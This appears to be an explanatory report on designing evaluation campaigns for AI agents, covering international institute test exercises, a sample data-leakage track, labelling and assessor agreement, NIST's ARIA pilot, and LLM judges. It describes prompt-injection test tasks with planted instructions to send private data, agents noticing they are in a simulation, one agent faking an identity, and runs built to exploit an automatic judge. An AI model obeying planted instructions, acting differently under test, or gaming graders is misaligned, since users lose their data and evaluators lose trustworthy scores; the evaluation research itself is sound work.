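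The companies that make agents have a say in these decisions. MLCommons lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the organisations whose people have worked in the group. They know how agents fail in practice, and a standard written without them might be unusable. However, whether a product is ready for testing is a judgement call with no published threshold, and a company may prefer that its own product be judged not ready. There is no sign that any company has delayed a test in this way. A campaign could easily remove the doubt by publishing the threshold in advance and letting people without a product in the test apply it.

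### How government institutes chose their subjects

The government network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first joint exercise in November 2024. The members wanted to practise testing together, so they chose school mathematics, reading comprehension and questions in 14 languages, which had little to do with danger, and they knew that at least two of the tests were too easy. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) shows that they needed the practice, because three institutes gave one model the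 same mathematics test and got scores more than five percentage points apart. Singapore's result rose from 89.9% to 96.2% once the teams had fixed differences in how their software read the answers and how long it allowed them to be. The second exercise, in early 2025, tested whether models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

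The third exercise, in July 2025, was the first on agents. It had two parts.

| | Data leakage and fraud | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | Singapore | United Kingdom |
| Who ran the main tests | Singapore | UK, EU AI Office, Australia |
| Other work | France and Kenya supplied tasks; six countries translated tasks and labelled results | Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped with the analysis |
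| Tests | 156 tasks in each of nine languages | 119 hacking exercises, ten attempts at each |

Seah and colleagues say that the members chose leakage and fraud after considering research on agent safety and common real-world risks. Criminals already used generative AI to write phishing emails, and companies were starting to use agents as personal assistants and in customer service, where they handle private information. These reasons are sensible, but Seah and colleagues don't say which other subjects the members considered or why they left them out.

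The choice also depended on what others had already published. The leakage and fraud tasks came from seven public datasets, including AgentDojo and AgentHarm, plus ten fraud tasks that Kenya wrote. Some of the public tasks were originally questions for chatbots, and the testers rewrote them as instructions to act. MLCommons depends on published work even more, since it treats the absence of a research benchmark as strong evidence that a job isn't ready for a product benchmark. So academics' interests shape both programmes. An open call would let a data protection authority or a trade union point out what is missing.

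The testers tested for leakage with three kinds of task. In the first, the user asked for something harmful, such as another person's chat history. In the second, the request was harmless, but a file or web page contained a planted instruction to send private data to a stranger. In the third, the request was harmless but easy to get wrong. For example, a user asked the agent to post some tweets from a file, and one tweet contained a password.

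The pass rates in this exercise reflect how competent the agents were as well as how safe. Across leakage and fraud, one agent passed 46% of tasks on average and the other 23%, while the best pass rates in the network's previous exercise, on conversations, were around 99%. Testers also failed agents for refusing harmless requests and, on the third kind of task, for being unable to use their tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of harmless tasks. Seah and colleagues recommend reporting a separate pass rate for each kind of task. Both agents were anonymous 2025 models, so these results can't be used to judge the agents on sale now.

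The testers' lessons about method have lasted better. They disagreed about what counted as a leak, for example whether an agent may send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name. Some agents identified the test as a simulation. One created a fake identity and applied for a US social security number, while advising the user to treat "such simulations" responsibly. Language models could not replace people as judges. The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the labels from two such models differed from human labels in about 23% and 28% of cases.

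The cybersecurity part tested whether agents could break into systems, a dangerous ability, rather than whether they would behave well in ordinary use. The choice of benchmark affected the success rate more than any setting the testers changed. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens, made almost no difference. Faults in the test environment mattered more. On one of the two benchmarks, a keyword search found signs of such faults in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. One task told agents to open "encrypt.txt" when the file was called "encrypt.py", which alone ruined four out of ten attempts.

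### A sample proposal: data leakage by office agents

The invented proposal below answers TREC's eight questions in about a page. It is about the office agent that has to send a supplier spreadsheet to an accountant. MLCommons would not test such an agent soon, because its first tests are for agents that serve the company deploying them, such as an airline's booking agent, and it has left agents that serve their user for later.

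1. Task. Each agent works at an invented company with a mailbox, a calendar and shared files. It receives 120 routine requests. In 40 of them, the files it needs also contain private data that the recipient should not see. In another 40, an email or document contains a planted instruction to send data to a stranger. The last 40 have no trap, so an agent that refuses everything will score badly.

2. Environment. The coordinators have built the mailbox and 30 practice requests, and will finish the rest by January. A person will complete every request by hand first, to prove that it is possible. Search commands and error messages match those of common office software. All agents run in identical copies of the environment.

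3. Labelling. Eight agents attempt each request five times, which produces 4,800 transcripts. Two assessors read each transcript for about six minutes. This takes 960 hours, or six people working full time for four weeks, and a third assessor settles disagreements. The labels are "done safely", "asked a sensible question", "leaked" and "not done, nothing leaked". A coordinator's university will pay the assessors from an existing grant.

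4. Automatic grading. Every private record contains a unique value, such as an invented account number. A script searches all outgoing messages, attachments and calendar invitations for these values. The coordinators will run it on 200 transcripts that people have already labelled and publish the number of leaks it missed. Human labels decide the official score.

5. Expected learning. Employers need to decide whether to let agents read staff mail. The track will show whether agents that finish more work also leak less, and whether planted instructions cause more leaks than carelessness does.

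6. Participants. Three university groups have agreed to enter. The coordinators will also test five widely sold agents, whether or not their makers sign up.

7. Reuse. Other researchers can use the environment, the practice requests and the script. A new agent will produce new transcripts, so anyone who wants a comparable score will need to pay for new labels.

8. Roles. One coordinator writes the requests, another maintains the environment and a third trains the assessors. The fourth, a hospital's data protection officer, writes down who may see what before testing starts. None of them works for a company whose agent is in the test.

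Several of these answers come from the government tests. The cybersecurity testers found that going beyond about five attempts barely reduced uncertainty, so ten would double the labelling bill for little benefit. The proposal leaves out malicious users because an agent should refuse them, whereas it should usually help a colleague who wants a spreadsheet sent. The data protection officer's list should settle most arguments like the one about the doctor before they reach an assessor.

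The track could still miss rare leaks. An agent that never leaked in its 400 attempts at risky requests could still have a true leak rate as high as about one in 130, and the real uncertainty would be larger because the attempts repeat the same 80 requests. An employer whose agents write thousands of emails a day should keep checking them even after a perfect score.

### Tracks that no developer asks for

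The proposal meets some of TREC's criteria. It has committed coordinators, and it would fit well with other tracks, since a fraud track could use the same mailbox. Its sixth answer would be a problem because three volunteer groups is a poor turnout by TREC's standards, and a committee that wanted a busy track could reasonably reject the proposal. But results for five agents on the market are more useful to an employer than results for twenty university prototypes.

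A safety track may be needed even when no developer volunteers. If every maker of office agents declined to enter, employers would have more reason to want the test, because they would have no other evidence about the agents' safety. The government institutes chose the two agents for their leakage and fraud tests themselves instead of relying on volunteers, selecting agents that differed in size and in whether the model was open. A committee could therefore replace the requirement for "enough interested researchers" with two questions: can the coordinators get access to the agents people use, and who will act on the results?

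The second of these is close to advice from France's institute for AI evaluation. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the institute's advice that evaluators with limited resources should first establish which decision their work will inform, for whom, and what result would change the next step. Proposers could also state the worst harm they think plausible and who would suffer it. Committee members will disagree about how to compare a leaked salary with a leaked refuge address, but they already make such comparisons when they choose tracks. With written answers, they would at least have to make them openly.

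The criterion on resources needs to be stricter than TREC's, because an agent track depends on software, which can break in ways that a search track's documents can't. A misnamed file can make a good agent look incompetent, or make a dangerous agent look safe by preventing it from completing a harmful action. The committee should ask to see a pilot before it accepts the track.

Developers' one strong objection to tests they didn't enter is that outsiders may set up the product badly and then publish a low score. Singapore's mathematics result shows that this can happen even when the testers are competent and well-intentioned. The coordinators could give each developer two weeks to check the settings and a few practice transcripts, and correct real mistakes before the official run. Developers that ignore the invitation would still be tested, and none could veto a track because they dislike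 its subject.

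## Finding people to label the data

A campaign can hire assessors, recruit subject experts, ask participants to label the data, or use crowd workers, who do small online tasks for a few pence each. Some campaigns also use language models, though people still have to check the labels. For the office agent with the supplier spreadsheet, the labeller could be a trained contractor, a data protection officer, an engineer at a rival company or a crowd worker. These people might well disagree about whether the agent should have sent the file.

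### Four kinds of labeller

| Labeller | Cost to the campaign | Skill | Independence | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired assessors | Wages and training | Careful readers who may not know the subject | High, if the organiser has no system in the test | A second assessor gives different labels |
| Domain experts | The highest hourly rate, and few have time | They know which mistakes matter | Depends on who employs them | Labels arrive late or cover only part of the test |
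| Participants | Almost nothing | They know the task well | Low, since they judge rivals and perhaps themselves | A team rates its own system higher than others do |
| Crowd workers | Little per label, but each item needs several labels | Varies from person to person | High, since few of them care who wins | Wrong answers on items with known labels |

According to *Test Collections*, a set of university lecture slides, hired assessors in TREC's main search task wrote fifty topics for each round and also labelled the results. They marked a document as relevant if they would use anything in it for a report on the topic. One topic asked about oil exploration near the Falkland Islands and ruled out exploration on the South American mainland. The assessor who set that limit should find it easier to apply than a stranger would.

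Some subjects need specialist labellers. Voorhees's *Building Reusable Test Collections* describes how TREC-COVID, a 2020 exercise on searching research papers about the pandemic, used people with biomedical expertise. Each early labelling period lasted less than ten days, and the organisers estimated that the labellers could get through about 100 documents per topic in that time.

INEX and the early rounds of WMT relied heavily on participants to label the data. WMT's teams spent hours comparing translations without seeing which system had produced each one. Using participants is cheap, and they understand the task, but a team that has worked on a system for a year may recognise its quirks even when the names are hidden. The final rankings can't show whether teams favoured themselves, so an organiser has to compare the labels each team gave its own system with those that other teams gave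 it on the same sentences. If a team prefers its own translations in 60% of comparisons and everybody else prefers them in 50%, the team is probably favouring itself. An organiser can prevent this by never giving a team its own output, although the team could still mark down a close rival.

*TREC 2012 Crowdsourcing Track* (Kazai, Lease and colleagues, 2012) describes a track devoted to testing crowd workers. The organisers asked each participating group to collect crowd labels for about 20,000 topic-document pairs, or twice as many if it also entered the image task. They scored these labels against a trusted set and against the consensus of all the groups. The usual remedy for careless workers is to ask several people and take the majority. If three workers are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time. But the campaign then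 pays for three times as many labels, and voting doesn't help if all three workers misread the instructions in the same way. Scoring labels against a consensus has the same weakness, since it rewards groups for making the same mistake.

### Pooling

Even cheap labellers can't read everything. TREC's pooling method works like this:

1. Each group submits a ranked list of up to 1,000 documents for every topic.
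2. The organisers take the top part of each list, traditionally the first 100 documents.
3. They merge these, remove duplicates and sort the rest by document number, so that the assessor can't see which system found a document or how highly it ranked it.
4. The assessor labels every document in this pool.
5. When the organisers compute scores, they count every document outside the pool as not relevant.

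TREC-COVID shows how much work this saves. By its fifth and last round, it had 50 topics and about 191,000 articles, or 9.6 million possible pairs of topic and article. Labelling them all at one minute each would take one person working full time about 80 years. The organisers collected about 69,000 labels, or 0.7% of the pairs. At the same rate, that would take 1,150 hours, though a difficult medical paper could easily take longer than a minute.

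Relevant documents that no run ranked highly go unlabelled. This did little harm in the early collections that Zobel tested, but it matters more as collections grow. Voorhees explains that systems tend to put documents containing a topic's words at the top of their rankings. The original pools were deep enough to include other documents too. In a much larger collection, documents containing the topic's words can fill the first 100 places, so the assessors rarely see relevant documents that use different words.

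Organisers have tried to find more relevant documents with a limited number of labels. TREC's Common Core track in 2017 used software that repeatedly picked the next document from whichever run had been supplying the most relevant ones. This finds relevant documents quickly, but it can be unfair. In one test, Voorhees gave the method an average of 300 labels per topic. One topic had 324 relevant documents, and a single run had 98 of them in its first 100 results. A third of the relevant documents the method found came from that run, which disadvantaged systems that had found different ones. Voorhees concluded that organisers should look for an unbiased set of relevant documents, even if it is smaller.

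Random sampling avoids this kind of favouritism. The *Overview of the TREC 2008 Enterprise Track* reports that the organisers labelled every document ranked in the top three, 20% of those ranked 4 to 25, and 10% of those ranked 26 to 75. Because they knew each document's chance of selection, they could estimate how many relevant documents they had missed, with each relevant document from the 20% group counting as about five.

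Pooling doesn't carry over to agents, whose transcripts all differ, but sampling does, and an organiser with a small budget will probably need it.

### Measuring disagreement

Suppose two assessors each read the same 1,000 transcripts and each mark 30 as harmful, but only 15 of these are the same. They agree on 970 transcripts, which sounds excellent. Most of that agreement, though, is about transcripts in which nothing happened. Researchers use other measures for this reason:

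- *Overlap* is the number of items that both assessors marked, divided by the number that at least one of them marked. Here it is 15 out of 45, or 0.33.
- *Cohen's kappa* corrects for agreement by chance. It is (*p* − *e*) / (1 − *e*), where *p* is the observed agreement and *e* is the agreement expected if both assessors handed out their labels at random. Here *p* is 0.97, *e* is about 0.942 and kappa is 0.48. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. *Fleiss's kappa* does the same for three or more assessors.
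- *Kendall's tau* compares two rankings of the same systems. It takes every pair of systems, subtracts the share of pairs that the rankings put in opposite orders from the share they put in the same order, and so runs from −1 to 1. Twenty agents make 190 pairs. A tau of 0.9 means that the two rankings disagree about nine or ten of them.

The first two measures evaluate the labels, and the third evaluates the competition's result. The main finding of research on TREC's assessors is that labels can score poorly on the first two measures while the rankings stay almost the same.

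### What happened when TREC changed its assessors

*Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (Voorhees, 2000) is the classic study of disagreement between assessors. Each topic from the 1995 round already had labels from one assessor, and Voorhees had two more people label a sample of up to 200 relevant and 200 non-relevant documents per topic. The assessors often disagreed. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) puts the average overlap at 0.36, meaning that two assessors agreed on little more than a third of the documents that either considered relevant. It also lists two older studies, which found overlaps of 0.30 and 0.49.

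Voorhees then tested whether this would have changed the outcome. Three assessors had labelled each of the 48 topics, so there were 3<sup>48</sup> ways to put together a full set by choosing one assessor's labels per topic. According to *26-Sep Voorhees* (2013), a post on a class blog, she drew 100,000 of these sets and ranked the systems with each. NIST reports a mean tau of 0.938 between rankings, which means that two rankings disagreed on average about roughly 3% of pairs of systems. It also reports similar results for different topics, measures and types of assessor, and for group as well as individual opinions. Parry and colleagues give the correlation as 0.890. The figures may differ because Voorhees's study also covered a later round, for which she compared NIST's labels with a set from the University of Waterloo.

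A strict assessor rejects documents from every system, so all the scores fall together, and one assessor's odd opinion about one topic has little effect on an average over 48 topics. This reasoning holds only if assessors don't favor a particular system. If a participant marks down a rival on every topic, averaging over more topics doesn't remove the bias.

A high tau can also hide the mistakes people care about most. Tau gives a swap between the two best systems the same weight as a swap between the two worst. And when the entrants range from very good to very bad, most pairs are easy to order, which raises tau without making the ranking of closely matched systems any more reliable.

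Parry and colleagues repeated the experiment on a popular 2019 collection, partly because newer collections give assessors less guidance. TREC's older topics included a paragraph explaining what the user wanted, but the 43 queries in this collection were only a few words long. Eight academics relabelled the results, averaging 1,125 labels each, and two of them judged each query's results. Their average overlap with the original assessors was only 0.15 on a four-grade relevance scale, and between 0.45 and 0.48 when the grades were reduced to relevant or not relevant.

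Much of the disagreement was about what the user wanted. For a query on speech disorders caused by cerebral palsy, one academic imagined the patient's brother or sister looking for information about the future. The other rejected nearly everything, having imagined somebody with medical knowledge who needed the specific types of disorder. Fleiss's kappa for this query was 0.06. Both readings are reasonable, so more careful labelling would not have produced agreement.

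Even so, the average tau was 0.897, though scores generally fell under the new labels and systems based on large language models changed rank more than the others. The researchers also treated the new labellers' judgments as a search system's results and scored them against the original labels, which gave 0.81 out of 1. The best automatic systems score between 0.78 and 0.80, so close to the human score that further gains may only mean a system has learned one assessor's preferences. A campaign with a long-running test could relabel part of it every few years to see whether the leading systems are still improving.

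### Topic authors, experts and outsiders

Organisers also need to know how much expertise judges need. *Relevance assessment* (Bailey, Craswell and colleagues, 2008) compared three groups of judges on a search task that required specialist knowledge. "Gold" judges were experts in the task and had written the topics, "silver" judges were experts who had not written the topics, and "bronze" judges had not written the topics and were not experts in the task. TREC participants served as the bronze judges and labelled 50 topics. The gold judges labelled only 33, which suggests that experts' time is hard to get.

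The three groups of judges often disagreed about individual documents. Their labels also led to small but consistent differences in system scores and rankings, which are more worrying than random noise because adding topics won't average them out. Bailey and colleagues concluded that bronze judges may be able to replace experts if readers compare systems cautiously, but that gold judges are still preferable.

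This is good news for a search campaign on a tight budget, since outsiders' labels will mostly put the systems in the right order, and missing one relevant document in ten does little damage to a ranking. It is less reassuring for safety benchmarks, because an outsider who doesn't know that a list of sick-leave dates is confidential will miss every leak of that kind, whichever agent is being tested.

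Organisers can give judges some of an expert's knowledge without taking much of the expert's time. The 2008 Enterprise track used real questions that people had emailed to CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and gave its judges the answers that CSIRO's staff had sent. In a safety campaign, organisers could give judges the data protection officer's list of who may see what. The officer would spend perhaps an hour on each scenario instead of reading thousands of transcripts.

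### NIST's ARIA pilot

NIST has tried this division of labour on AI applications. Its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme ran a pilot, ARIA 0.1, in autumn 2024. Five organisations submitted seven applications, according to Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. These were chatbots, not agents with access to tools. Each had at least one of three jobs: discussing television series without spoilers, planning meals around a user's diet, or giving travel advice. The spoilers stood in for private or dangerous information, so NIST could study leaks without using real data.

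| Level of testing | Purpose | Who did the testing |
|---|---|---|
| Model testing | Check that the application does what its maker claims | Usually one engineer, with scripted questions |
| Red teaming | Try to make the application break its rules | Members of the public |
| Field testing | See what happens in ordinary use | Volunteers |

*The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters et al., 2024) explains that NIST recruited the testers and supplied the annotators. The companies that submitted applications did neither job. *The NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus et al., 2024) states that testers were not supposed to know which application they were using, and that NIST planned to find the field testers among federal employees. The red teamers came through the non-profit Humane Intelligence,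 which let any US resident aged 18 or over sign up. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak et al., 2025) reports that 457 people enrolled. The results in *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall et al., 2025) include the opinions of 51 red teamers and 19 field testers.

Red teamers reported how many of their attacks had worked, but trained annotators also judged the dialogues. That is sensible, because someone who has spent an hour trying to extract a spoiler may be too ready to claim success. An application could break its rules by releasing something forbidden or by withholding something harmless, so a chatbot that refused every question about television could not get a perfect score.

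Seven annotators did all the labelling. NIST (2025) counts 1,582 annotations on 508 dialogues, and four of the seven worked on the question of whether an application had broken its rules. They received training, feedback and a quality check, as NIST's *ARIA Annotation* sets out, and NIST also calibrated some of their labels. The totals before and after are quite different:

| Did the application break its rules? | Before calibration | After calibration |
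|---|---|---|
| Yes | 185 | 49 |
| No | 445 | 218 |
| Unable to tell | 111 | none listed |
| No determination, because of an earlier answer | 223 | none listed |

Among clear answers, the rate of rule-breaking was 29% before calibration and 18% after. The calibrated set is much smaller and may contain a different mix of dialogues, so calibration probably doesn't explain the whole gap. But anyone quoting a single rate from this pilot would have to say which set of labels it came from.

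The users' opinions differed from the annotators' too. NIST converted both to a risk score from 0 to 10. In field tests of one television chatbot, the score was 0 based on whether users said they had seen spoilers, but 3.26 based on whether annotators found broken rules. Perhaps people who haven't seen a series can't recognise a spoiler. The two scores were almost equal for the travel application, and the users' score was higher for the meal planner. With 19 field testers, these differences could easily be due to chance. Still, an agent's user often has no way of knowing that the agent has leaked something, so organisers shouldn't rely on users to report it.

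The meal planner's score also depended heavily on who tested it. It scored 6.30 in the engineer's scripted test, 3.39 with red teamers and 2.80 with ordinary users. NIST uses the highest of the three as the overall score, so one engineer's small set of questions decided the published figure. Greenberg and colleagues warn against using the pilot to rank models, because its scores don't yet include any measure of uncertainty. A first attempt with seven annotators can't support a ranking, and NIST was right not to publish one.

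### A budget for 12,000 transcripts

A campaign for agents would need far more labels than ARIA's pilot did. Suppose it has 200 scenarios and 20 agents, and each agent tries each scenario three times:

| Item | Calculation | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| First label | 200 × 20 × 3 = 12,000 transcripts at 15 minutes | 3,000 |
| Second label for a tenth of them | 1,200 transcripts at 15 minutes | 300 |
| Total | | 3,300 |

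Six people working full time would need about fourteen weeks, roughly three to seven times as long as for a typical TREC track. At an invented rate of $40 an hour, the work would cost $132,000, not including training or time spent settling disagreements.

The 15 minutes are also an assumption. An assessor can check a transcript that has four tool calls in two minutes, but one in which the agent opened sixty files could take an hour. A pilot with fifty transcripts would give a much better estimate, and it would be wise to run one before promising a publication date.

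The second labels would measure disagreement better if more of them went to harmful transcripts than in a random tenth. If 3% of transcripts contain harm, a random 1,200 will include only about 36 harmful ones, too few to tell whether assessors recognise the different kinds of harm. In the same 300 hours, the campaign could get second labels for all of the roughly 360 transcripts that the first assessor marked as harmful, and for a random sample of about 840 others.

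A campaign that doesn't have 3,300 hours for labelling could sample as the Enterprise track did. Suppose a script that searches for private data flags 600 of the 12,000 transcripts. Assessors read all 600 and find 300 real leaks. They also read a random 1,140 of the other 11,400, or 10%, and find six leaks that the script missed. Multiplying those six by ten gives about 60 missed leaks, for an estimated total of 360, or 3% of all transcripts. The work takes 435 hours instead of 3,000. If the campaign had labelled only the flagged transcripts, it would have reported 2.5% and not known that the script had missed any leaks.

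However, the sample for any single agent is small. If the flags are spread evenly, assessors read 57 of each agent's 570 unflagged transcripts. An agent with no leaks in those 57 could still be leaking in about 5% of the 570. Sampling is therefore a good way to estimate how common leaks are across the industry, but it works poorly for clearing a single product for use.

I would give the bulk of the reading to hired assessors.

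### When a stable ranking is not enough

TREC's organisers could accept disagreement between assessors because they wanted to know which search methods worked better. Someone choosing between two agents is in much the same position. But an employer may also need to know whether any agent is safe enough to use, which a ranking can't show.

Suppose the employer will accept leaks in at most 1% of jobs. A strict assessor, who counts any unnecessary name as a leak, finds leaks in 4% of one agent's transcripts and 2% of another's. A lenient assessor, who counts only bank details and the like, finds them in 0.8% and 0.4%. Both assessors rank the agents in the same order, so tau is 1. But the employer should reject both agents if it uses the strict assessor's labels, and could use either agent if it goes by the lenient assessor's.

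When a harm is rare, even a careful assessor's false alarms can outnumber the real cases. Suppose three of an agent's 600 transcripts contain a real leak. An assessor who catches 90% of leaks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless transcripts will report about nine leaks, six of them false. The reported rate will be 1.4%, nearly three times the true rate of 0.5%.

In principle, an organiser can correct for this:

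true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

With the figures above, the formula gives back 0.5%. But it needs an accurate false alarm rate, which is hard to get. If the organiser believes the assessor wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless transcripts when the real figure is 1%, the formula gives a true rate of about 1.1%, which is over the employer's limit. If the organiser believes the false alarm rate is 1.5%, the result is slightly below zero.

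Checking the labels themselves is safer. A second assessor can review every reported leak, which would remove most of the false alarms and in this example means reading only nine transcripts. Missed leaks are harder to find because they could be in any of the other 591 transcripts, so the random second labels are worth paying for here. The organiser should also publish the rule for what counts as a leak, along with the leak rate under a stricter and a looser version of it. Then an employer who cares only about bank details doesn't have to reject an agent for mentioning a colleague's name.

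## Using language models as graders

A campaign can also use an LLM judge, a large language model that labels data in place of a human assessor. The organiser writes a prompt with the question, the text and a description of each grade, and the model returns a label. In a search track, the label is often a number from 0 (an irrelevant passage) to 3. For the office agent, the organiser could supply the whole transcript and ask whether any email to the accountant contained an employee's bank details.

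The main attraction of using language models as graders is their lower cost. Farzi, Hagen and colleagues (2026) say in *Auto-Judge* that a large campaign such as TREC still easily costs tens of thousands of dollars, despite long efforts to make labelling cheaper. A model can also assist an assessor instead of replacing one, for example by removing clearly irrelevant passages before a person reads the rest.

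In the TREC call for 2027, NIST describes automatic assessment as a research topic and not yet accepted practice, but concedes that research on generated answers can't do without it. Proposers may plan to use an LLM judge, but they must validate it, and a correlation with past TREC rankings "is not sufficient". NIST points out that participants will use their results in publications for years.

### UMBRELA and the case for replacing assessors

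Researchers at Microsoft's search engine Bing found that a language model labelled search results more accurately than any outside labellers they had hired. They released no software, so Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues built an open-source version in *UMBRELA* (2024). On five years of older TREC data, its labels ranked systems much as human labels had.

TREC's 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation gave UMBRELA a harder test, because the queries were new and no model could have memorised the answers. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, 2024) covers 77 runs from 19 teams and compares four ways of labelling: people alone, UMBRELA alone, people judging what UMBRELA had let through, and people correcting UMBRELA's labels. The study had fully human labels for 27 queries.

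The rankings from UMBRELA alone and from people alone had a Kendall's tau of 0.89, so they disagreed about roughly one pair of systems in eighteen. Parry and colleagues found almost exactly the same agreement between two sets of human labels. UMBRELA gave higher labels than the human assessors did, but raising every system's score does little harm to a ranking. Adding people to the labelling process didn't bring the rankings any closer to the fully human one. Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that UMBRELA could replace human labels for measuring how well whole runs perform.

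How well a language model grades depends on the model and the task. In *Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?*, Farzi and Dietz (2025) got results comparable to GPT-4o's with DeepSeek V3 but worse results with smaller models. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues gave GPT-4o a different task from the same 2024 track, deciding whether a cited document supports the sentence that cites it. The model's labels matched those of people labelling from scratch only 56% of the time.

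### Soboroff's ceiling

Ian Soboroff, who chairs TREC's program committee, co-wrote the large-scale study. Two months before it appeared, he had argued for nearly the opposite conclusion in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2024).

The argument starts from the observation that retrieval and evaluation are the same problem, since search systems and LLM judges both predict which documents are relevant. If the judge were better at this than the systems being tested, its owner should use it as a search system. If the judge instead writes the answer key, no system can score higher than one that copies the judge's answers.

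Suppose ten documents are relevant but the language model used as a judge labels only eight of them relevant. A system that returns those eight gets perfect precision. A better system that returns all ten gets 0.8, because the two documents the judge missed count as errors. A later, improved model would therefore score lower than the model that wrote the labels.

Soboroff had seen an extreme version of this in 2001 with labels drawn at random from the pool. The best systems looked like the worst, because the random labels tended to favour documents that many systems had found. The best systems had earned their real scores partly by finding documents that others missed.

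Human labels also set a ceiling, as Soboroff accepts, because a system that outperforms the assessor loses points. But people are the ones who use search engines, so their judgment is a sensible standard even when it is imperfect.

Soboroff also allows an exception for a judge that has more information than the systems it grades, for instance because its developers trained it on human labels for the test topics. This exception matters a lot for agents because an organiser can give the judge the data protection officer's list of who may see what and the invented account numbers hidden in the files. Spotting a leak with this information is much easier than avoiding one without it, so the ceiling is probably a smaller problem for agent safety than for search.

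### Circularity

An evaluation is circular when the judge and the system share a model or a method, so that the score partly measures how alike they are. Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues (2023) raised this problem early in *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment*, although their own test with GPT-3.5 had produced a tau of 0.86. They suggested that a good judge might be too expensive to run inside a search engine, which would help prevent circularity, but noted that a system could limit the expense by using the judge only to reorder its top few results.

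A University of Waterloo team did something very similar in the 2024 track, building a run to exploit the automatic judge, as Clarke and Dietz (2024) describe in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*. The team merged the top 20 documents from each of 15 preliminary runs, had GPT-4o grade them, and then had a model compare the best ones in pairs. The resulting run ranked fifth under UMBRELA's labels but 28th under human labels.

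Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if everyone did this. They reordered each submitted run using UMBRELA's labels and scored the results once with those labels and once with human labels.

| Systems compared | Tau between UMBRELA and people, runs as submitted | Tau after reordering |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 10 | not given | 0.38 |
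| Top 5 | not given | −0.40 |

A tau of −0.40 among five systems means the two rankings put seven of the ten pairs in opposite orders. Twelve systems now scored above 0.95 out of 1 with UMBRELA's labels, but 0.68 to 0.72 with human labels.

The simulation is a worst case because every system gets the judge's exact labels, and 27 queries are too few to rank the top five reliably. The left-hand column may be more damaging, because even before any reordering, UMBRELA and the human assessors ranked 24% of pairs differently among the top 20 systems, which researchers most want to compare. Weak systems that were easy to rank helped raise the overall figure to 0.89.

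A ban on using the judge inside a system would be hard to defend, because the reordering also improved the systems' scores with human labels, which gives honest teams a good reason to do it. When the same Waterloo team used a language model to reorder the track's baseline run, the run rose from ninth place to fourth with human labels. *Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers already tune their systems with LLM judges, so a system can drift towards what a judge scores highly without anybody intending to cheat. Better models won't solve the problem, because developers can use them in their systems too.

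### Why past rankings are not enough

Circularity is the best reason for NIST's rule. A judge whose rankings of systems from 2021 match human rankings perfectly can still misjudge systems built around a model like itself, because none of the 2021 systems used a modern language model. Old labels are also public, so they may have been in the judge's training data.

Bad labels can also produce a good ranking. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) cites research on conversation systems in which the automatic and human rankings matched perfectly, while agreement on individual labels varied from 0.12 to 0.61 depending on the measure. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 LLM judges and found 36 whose scores correlated strongly with people's (0.80 or more), but only 27 of those also agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another.

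The errors also tend to push scores up. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies judges that overrate passages, and *UNH @ Rag4Reports* (Tran, McCarthy and colleagues) cites it as evidence that long passages and superficial word matches raise scores. A correlation between rankings would not reveal the inflation if every system's score rose together.

### The AutoJudge track

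TREC's AutoJudge track tests LLM judges using other tracks' runs and human labels. The coordinators remove the teams' names from the runs, and the groups that built the judges predict how the systems will rank before the assessors' labels are available. Because of this timing, the judges can't have been trained on the labels, and they are tested on current systems instead of old ones.

Clarke and Dietz, who wrote the strongest criticism of UMBRELA, are among the coordinators. *TREC Auto-Judge*, by Dietz, Farzi and colleagues, proposes measuring agreement on rankings, on individual labels and on which of two answers is better. They would name the judge with the highest average "BEST Auto-Judge" and encourage researchers to use it when human labels are unavailable. That advice is useful to someone who has to pick a judge, but the best judge in a weak field may still not be good enough. For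 the second year, they plan to add runs designed to fool the judges.

For 2026, TREC Auto-Judge released runs from two tracks on 26 August and moved the deadline for judges from 30 September to 14 October. It scheduled the comparison with human labels for after the November conference. Farzi and colleagues tried some simple judges on an earlier pilot, which used runs from TREC 2025. One of these judges used no language model; it counted matching words and penalised very short or very long answers.

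| Judge | Trustworthiness of news (DRAGUN) | Answers with citations (RAG) | Facts covered in news reports (RAGTIME) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching and length | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

The figures are Kendall's tau against each track's official ranking. A judge with a tau of 0.51 puts about a quarter of all pairs of systems in the wrong order. On DRAGUN, the word counter beat both language models overall but did worse on a measure that gives more weight to the top systems. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may well do better.

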